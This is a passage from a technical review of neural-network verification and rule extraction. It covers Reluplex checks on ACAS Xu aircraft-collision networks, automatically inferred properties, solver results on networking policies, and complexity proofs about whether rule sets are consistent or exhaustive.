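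In the paper's small example, the query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, which forces one hidden unit's output to 0.5 while its weighted sum is still 0. Raising the sum to 0.5 moves the input to 0.5 as well, and all the constraints are satisfied. The search ends without trying any unit both on and off.

If a unit needs repair five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In the false alarm rule "if x exceeds 0.5, alarm", the condition keeps the first unit on, so only the second can need a split. When the second unit is off, the output is x, which exceeds 0.5 as the rule requires. When it is on, the output is 2 − x, and x = 2 is a counterexample. In the aircraft networks, it was often enough to split about 10% of the units, which fixed the rest as on or off.

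Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules by hand and tested each on one or more networks. In the table, "clear" is short for "clear of conflict", and the hours are totals over the networks where Reluplex reached an answer.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear" below a fixed limit | 45 | true of 41, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same condition: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | true of 1, false of 35 | 23 |
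| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | true of all | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | true of all | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | true | 5 |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | true | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previously "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 |
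| 9. Intruder near, previously "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | true | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | true | 6 |

The counterexample to rule 8 was a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table there, and the developers planned to retrain it.

Rule 7 is the only one whose condition allows every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full range of speeds, and Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it. Larger regions take longer to check because fewer units are fixed in advance. In a separate test, Reluplex checked whether small changes to one particular input could change the advisory. Proving that they couldn't took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

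One small caveat is that the program uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could make a proof wrong even though the algorithm is sound in theory. Katz and colleagues monitor the accumulated error and restart from the original equations if it gets too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct answers.

### Rules proposed from activation patterns

A person had to think of each of those ten rules. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) generates candidate rules automatically and then uses Reluplex to prove them. The work used 384,221 labelled inputs and one of the 45 networks, which applies when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time is left before loss of vertical separation.

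Their candidates are activation patterns that specify whether certain hidden units are on or off. There are two kinds:

- An input rule fixes units in every layer up to some depth, so its region is convex, like an activation region.
- A layer rule fixes units in a single layer only. Its region is the exact union of many input-rule regions.

To find layer rules, they record which units are on for each input and train a decision tree to predict the advisory from these states. They keep the branches that make no mistakes on the data and check them with Reluplex. If it finds a counterexample, they add more units to that branch's pattern and try again.

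The most common pattern in the fifth layer predicted "clear of conflict" and matched 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. The rule was false as first proposed. A stricter version, which fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units, took less than five minutes to prove. Gopinath and colleagues don't report how many inputs matched the stricter version, so the 28% describes only the original, false rule.

They then broke the original pattern into input rules and proved all 3,600 that they tried, taking an average of one minute each. These rules came from 5,532 inputs (1.4% of the data), or about 1.5 inputs per rule. Each rule's region also contains unrecorded inputs, but describing the network this way is close to writing one rule per data point.

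To make the rules readable, Gopinath and colleagues calculated a box inside each region, as Logemann and Veith did. They also kept each box within the range of its supporting inputs, so a rule with only one or two supporting inputs gets a very thin box. As printed, 18 of the 20 boxes in an appendix have no width in at least one variable, usually the intruder's heading. The other two each fill about a millionth of the network's input range.

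They also print boxes for some high-support patterns that Reluplex could not prove within 12 hours, so not every published box is a proved rule. One example in the main text requires an angle that is at least −0.314 and at most −3.14. No angle satisfies this, so the rule is trivially sound. (The limits are presumably the wrong way round.)

For one combination of distance, direction and heading, the network outputs "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Domain experts confirmed that this rule was valid and said it was new to them.

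The rules for turns are much more fragmented. In the fifth layer, the largest pattern for any turn matched 2,133 inputs, about a fiftieth as many as the largest for "clear of conflict". As with the robot arm, the part of the space where a mistake could cause a collision needs many more rules than the easy part.

The patterns worked better as intermediate steps in proofs of rules that people had already written. Reluplex can prove that condition A leads to a pattern and that the pattern leads to advisory B, instead of proving directly that A leads to B. This cut one proof from 31 minutes to 7. Rule 6 in the table, which had taken Katz and colleagues 50 hours, timed out after 12 hours when Gopinath and colleagues tried to prove it directly. They split the proof into parts and ran them in parallel. The parts that used the pattern took an hour, and the longest of the remaining jobs took 2 hours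 and 10 minutes.

### Seams between networks

Two sound rules can't conflict if they describe the same network, but here they may describe different ones. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a design that divides the input space into 45 sub-spaces, each with its own network. The advice can change abruptly where the system switches from one network to another.

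Gopinath and colleagues proved that their network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Rule 2 in the table covers the same region for the 36 networks with a different previous advisory. In 35 of them, Reluplex found an input in that region for which "clear of conflict" has the worst score of the five options. At least three of those 35 have the same time value as Gopinath and colleagues' network and differ from it only in the previous advisory.

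Rules extracted from these networks would conflict if their conditions left out the previous advisory. Both rules would be true, even though a conflict normally proves that one is false, so deleting either would remove a correct description of the system. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

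The solution is to include the previous advisory and the time value in every rule's condition. With all seven inputs, the 45 networks together form a single function, so any remaining conflict is an extraction error.

The networks' behavior also seems to change along the time variable. Katz and colleagues tested rule 3 on 42 networks, leaving out the three for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and times of 60, 80 and 100 seconds. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks rules one activation region at a time. In the networks that violated rule 3, it found violations in the first region it examined. If both results are right, those networks must be among the omitted three. Their different behavior is reasonable, since the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

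Merging rules across the boundary between two networks is riskier than merging them within one network, because separately trained networks may give different outputs for any input. Within a single ReLU network, neighbouring regions always give the same output at their shared boundary.

Proofs about single networks also leave out what happens over time, so a rule can be true of its network without keeping the aircraft apart. Each advisory becomes the "previous advisory" for the next decision, so an encounter can switch between networks many times as the aircraft moves. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this full loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and found the compressed system unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight.

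### Bounding a region from inside and outside

Reluplex checks a region that someone has already chosen. In *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), Dathathri, Gao and Murray instead start with an output, such as "push left", and calculate two simple regions in the input space. The outer region contains every input that leads to the output, and the inner region contains only inputs that do.

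For the alarm, an outer region might run from 0.4 to 1.6 and an inner one from 0.6 to 1.4. The rules "if x is from 0.6 to 1.4, alarm" and "if x is below 0.4 or above 1.6, no alarm" are then both sound. Neither rule covers the strips between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 1.4 and 1.6, but the analyst knows exactly where these strips are, unlike the gaps between boxes drawn around data.

The method moves backward through the network one layer at a time. At each layer it looks for a simple boundary that separates all the inputs leading to the output from sampled counterexamples, and it proves that the boundary is valid. For a network that balanced a pole on a cart, each outer region took less than five minutes to compute and consisted of two half-spaces joined with "or". The network has only two actions, so everything outside the outer region for "left" is an inner region for "right".

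The simple shapes can still be precise. For a toy network with two inputs, Dathathri and colleagues used the two regions to check whether the class could change near each of 50 points, and got a definite answer for 49. The computing time grows about linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of units in a layer.

### Checking a policy over its operating range

More recent work applies solvers to policies that control computer networks. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) studies three such policies: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; CMARS, which divides radio capacity between groups of users; and Aurora, which sets the rate at which a computer sends data.

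Earlier checks on such policies tested small changes around a state that an expert had picked. Zangooei and colleagues let the state vary over a whole range. Nobody knows in advance which action is correct in each state, so their rules compare two runs of the same policy on slightly different inputs. For example, if the measured network speed rises slightly, Pensieve shouldn't lower the video quality by three or more levels.

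Proving such a rule requires listing every forbidden pair of actions and using a solver to check whether any input can produce each one. Pensieve has six quality levels, so this rule has six forbidden pairs. The largest CMARS networks, with 30 possible allocations, needed 210 queries for one rule. Each query could run for up to 600 seconds on each of up to three solvers, so one solver could take up to 35 hours for that rule.

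The most striking counterexample comes from CMARS. In a lightly loaded state, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 of their range raised the allocation from 3 units to 29 out of 30. A check around chosen points would probably have missed this. If it allowed changes of 0.01 in either direction on all 19 inputs, each point would cover about one part in 10³² of the input space, so the expert would have had to pick almost exactly the right state. (Zangooei and colleagues don't count how many of their counterexamples point checks would have missed.)

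In the Aurora results, all three solvers proved all three rules when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range. Over the full range, one solver found violations of every rule, and the other two ran out of time. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the restricted region is only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the envelope's volume, and the violations lie outside it.

As with the F-15 network, the results are guaranteed only until further training changes the network. Some Pensieve queries that a solver had proved safe became unsafe after more training.

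Rules of this type reveal less about a network than those for ACAS Xu, because they limit how much the action can change but don't specify the action. As Zangooei and colleagues point out, a policy that always takes the same action would satisfy all of them.

### How large a network can be

Solvers have become much faster since Reluplex. The original aircraft checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks, though every solver may not have finished every check within that limit.

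The trade-off that limited Thrun's method remains. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) compares an exact analysis of the aircraft networks with a faster one that overestimates the possible outputs. The faster version could verify only some of the networks. The exact version gave correct results for rule 2 but did not finish on three networks within 48 hours.

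Each aircraft network has only about 13,000 weights and biases. The Pensieve networks are somewhat larger, and Zangooei and colleagues tested two sizes that earned nearly the same reward. The smaller, with 27,142 parameters, left about 45% fewer queries unanswered than the larger, with 103,174. For the larger network, about 60% of the answered queries were answered by one solver but not the other, so an analyst with a single solver would have proved much less.

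Verification has no fixed maximum network size, because the difficulty also depends on the region and on what the network has learned. Most Pensieve queries finished when each input was limited to 60% or 80% of its range, but many more timed out over the full range. Still, the language model Gao and colleagues extracted rules from has 0.8 billion parameters, nearly 8,000 times as many as the larger Pensieve network.

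## Deciding whether a set of rules is contradictory or complete

Solvers have proved individual rules about small networks, but some runs ended without an answer. Wurm studied how hard such checks are in general, along with two problems that depend only on the rules: whether any network could obey all of them, and whether they leave any choice about its output. He proved that all three problems are hard for general rules. If every region is a single box, contradictions become easy to find, but it is still hard to show that the rules have no gaps.

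Thrun had already verified extracted rules, as had Gopinath and colleagues, although Wurm writes that he knew of no earlier attempt. His new contribution is the analysis of how hard this verification is. The paper circulated as a preprint, and BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Publikationen Adrian Wurm* also lists it in the proceedings of IJCNN 2025, a neural network conference in Rome.

### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

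Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive if it permits at most one output for every input. Neither property implies the other. Each set in the table starts with the rule "if x is at most 0, the output is 0".

| Second rule | Consistent | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|
| if x is at least 0, the output is 0 | yes | yes |
| none | yes | no |
| if x is at least −1, the output is 1 | no | yes |
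| if x is from −1 to 1, the output is 1 | no | no |

In the third set, the output must be both 0 and 1 for inputs from −1 to 0, so the rules permit no output there, which still counts as "at most one".

Neither property depends on the network the rules came from. The first set in the table is consistent and exhaustive, but it is false of the alarm network, which outputs 1 at x = 1. Wurm also proves that if the regions are all some distance apart and each conclusion allows at least one output, some ReLU network satisfies all the rules. The three printed F-15 boxes are narrowly separated, so some network satisfies all three flight rules, but this doesn't show that NASA's network did.

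Wurm's consistency is stricter than the absence of conflicts. The rules "if x is below 0, the output is 0" and "if x is above 0, the output is 1" never apply to the same input, but no ReLU network can obey both, because its output can't jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Exhaustiveness is also much stricter than what El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, which only requires the rules to cover a sample. For example, the single rule "the output is always between −1 and 1" covers every input but doesn't determine the output for any of them.

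### Checking rules against a network

Wurm shows that checking whether rules are true of a given ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample quickly shows that a rule is false, but no known method always proves a true rule quickly. "Complete" here means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) had already noted that checking that a requirement holds for every input is co-NP-complete.

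A counterexample is an input, which might take too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues overlooked this. They instead record which hidden units are on. The network is linear once this pattern is fixed, so linear programming can quickly find an input that breaks the rule, if there is one. Checking is therefore fast when there are few ReLU units. A network with 20 has about a million patterns, and a computer can test them all. Wurm's proof uses the same kind of record.

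To show that the problem is hard, Wurm turns 3SAT logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. In a smaller example with the clauses "A or B" and "not A", making A false and B true satisfies both.

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let f be the function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The network works in three stages:

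1. For each variable x, compute a "true" signal f(2x − 1) and a "false" signal f(1 − 2x). At most one of them is positive, and at x = 0.5 both are 0.
2. For each clause, add the signals it mentions and apply f to the sum.
3. Add the values of all q clauses, subtract q − 1 and apply ReLU.

In the example, the inputs A = 0 and B = 1 give both clauses the value 1, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we add the clause "not B", the puzzle has no solution. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 then always fails some clause. That clause's signals are also all 0 at the original inputs, so the output is 0 everywhere. The rule "if all inputs are from 0 to 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

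The first proof by Katz and colleagues relied on a component that was supposed to accept only inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it also accepted everything in between. Wurm's network doesn't need such a component.

The rule in Wurm's proof applies to a single box, so restricting rules to boxes doesn't make them easy to check. Restricting the network's width doesn't help much either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) encode the true/false values of all of a puzzle's variables as the base-4 digits of one input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. "A false, B true" becomes 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. The unused digits leave gaps between the codes, so a continuous network can tell them apart. Part of the network raises the output for inputs that aren't close to a valid code.

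Checking whether a network's output is at least 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1 is co-NP-complete, even if the network has only one input and four units per layer. With one unit per layer the check is easy, because the output never changes direction and has few linear pieces. The cases of two and three units are still open.

Rules about what happens over time can be harder still. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study networks whose output becomes their next input in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network, with four units per layer, can ever get from one given box to another. If the number of steps is limited, the question is decidable but still hard.

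### Finding conflicts between rules

Suppose each of k rules assigns a single class to a single box in d dimensions. Checking whether two boxes overlap takes at most d comparisons, one for each variable. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the time grows in proportion to k²d. Checking the three F-15 boxes takes at most 12 comparisons. A set as large as Thrun's 10,000 robot-arm rules would take about 250 million, which a computer can do in seconds.

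If the conclusions are output ranges, we also have to compare those. Checking pairs is still enough, because if every two of several intervals share a point, they all share one. This isn't true of conclusions that combine several outputs in one inequality. For example, three rules could require $y_1 \ge 1$, $y_2 \ge 1$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$ for the same input. Any two of these can hold together, but not all three.

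Slanted regions are not much of a problem. If each condition joins linear inequalities with "and", linear programming can quickly tell whether two regions overlap. The difficulty comes from conditions that join many "or" statements with "and". Wurm's proof needs only two rules:

- for every input, the output is 0;
- if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and these values solve the puzzle, the output is 1.

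These rules conflict exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether they conflict is as hard as solving it.

An "or" between whole boxes is easy to handle, because "if A or B, then C" can be split into two rules. CFIRE's formulas have this form. But if a condition joins 20 clauses with "and", and each clause offers three options, splitting it can produce 3²⁰ boxes, or about 3.5 billion. M-of-N rules can grow in the same way, since "at least 10 of these 20 tests" stands for 184,756 different sets of ten tests.

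In his conclusion, Wurm says these checks are in co-NP, but for consistency he proves only that the problem is co-NP-hard. One of his open questions is how large the smallest network that obeys a consistent set of M-of-N rules must be.

### Finding gaps

Exhaustiveness is hard to check even if every region is a box. Wurm's proof encodes a Boolean formula using variables that run from 0 to 2, with the lower half representing false and the upper half true. The output must be 0 wherever at least one of the formula's clauses is false. He writes this as one rule, but it can be split into one box per clause.

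In the earlier example, "A or B" fails on the square where both variables are between 0 and 1. "Not A" fails where A is between 1 and 2, whatever the value of B. Together these boxes cover everything except the square where A is between 0 and 1 and B is between 1 and 2, which represents the solution "A false, B true". Adding the clause "not B" covers that square too. The boxes leave a gap exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

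The rules in the published proof don't cover inputs outside the range from 0 to 2, so the set is never exhaustive as written. Adding rules that set the output to 0 for those inputs, with two boxes for each variable, fixes the proof.

A gap depends on all the boxes together, so comparing pairs of boxes doesn't find it. One direct method cuts each variable's range at the edges of every box and checks each cell of the resulting grid. With k boxes and d inputs, there can be (2k + 1)^d cells. For 20 boxes, that is 1,681 cells with two inputs and about 116 million with five. For 10,000 boxes and five inputs, it is about 3 × 10²¹. Better methods can skip many cells, but none is known to be fast for every set of boxes when there are many inputs.

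### Why exhaustive rules describe only constant functions

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, it can describe only a constant function.

The proof assumes that a network obeys the rules and is not constant. Then there is a small box where its output has a nonzero slope and where each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere. Wurm builds a second network that first shifts every input inside this box in one direction, by half the distance to the nearest face. Inputs on the faces or outside the box stay where they are. For each input inside the box, the second network gives the output that the original gives at another point in the box, where the same rules apply. The second network therefore obeys all the rules but computes a different function, so the rules are not exhaustive.

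The alarm network, for example, outputs x when x is between 0 and 1. The shift moves 0.5 to 0.75, so the second network outputs 0.75 at x = 0.5. The rule "if x is from 0 to 1, the output is from 0 to 1" is true of both networks.

The printed formula for the shift is wrong because it adds the same amount to every variable, which would leave an output such as $x_1 - x_2$ unchanged. It also omits the factor of one half, but this omission is harmless. The surrounding text describes the shift correctly, so the theorem holds for numerical outputs.

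It doesn't hold for classes, a restriction that Wurm doesn't mention. Suppose a network gives class A the score −x and class B the score x, and chooses the class with the higher score. It chooses A when x is below 0 and B when x is above 0, and the scores tie at 0. Three rules describe this completely, although the network's choice is not constant.

The theorem also does not apply to rules whose conclusions are linear formulas. Under Wurm's definition, a conclusion can mention only the output, whereas "if x is from 0 to 1, the output is x" relates the output to the input. The second network breaks this rule at x = 0.5. This is why the exact conversions described earlier can determine a sloping function everywhere with finitely many rules.

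Monotonicity rules, such as "raising this input never lowers the output", also relate outputs to inputs. Every constant function obeys them, so they are always consistent with each other, but they can't determine a function by themselves.

Rules that give output intervals can determine a sloping output closely but not exactly. If we cut the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal pieces and give the alarm network's output range on each, any function that satisfies all 100 rules is within 0.01 of the network there. The number of rules grows quickly with the number of inputs, since cutting each of five inputs into 100 pieces produces 10 billion boxes, each needing its own rule.

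The exact output often doesn't matter, though. The three sound alarm rules from the first section are not exhaustive, because infinitely many networks satisfy them. But for every input, they determine whether the output is above 0.5, and therefore whether the alarm goes off.
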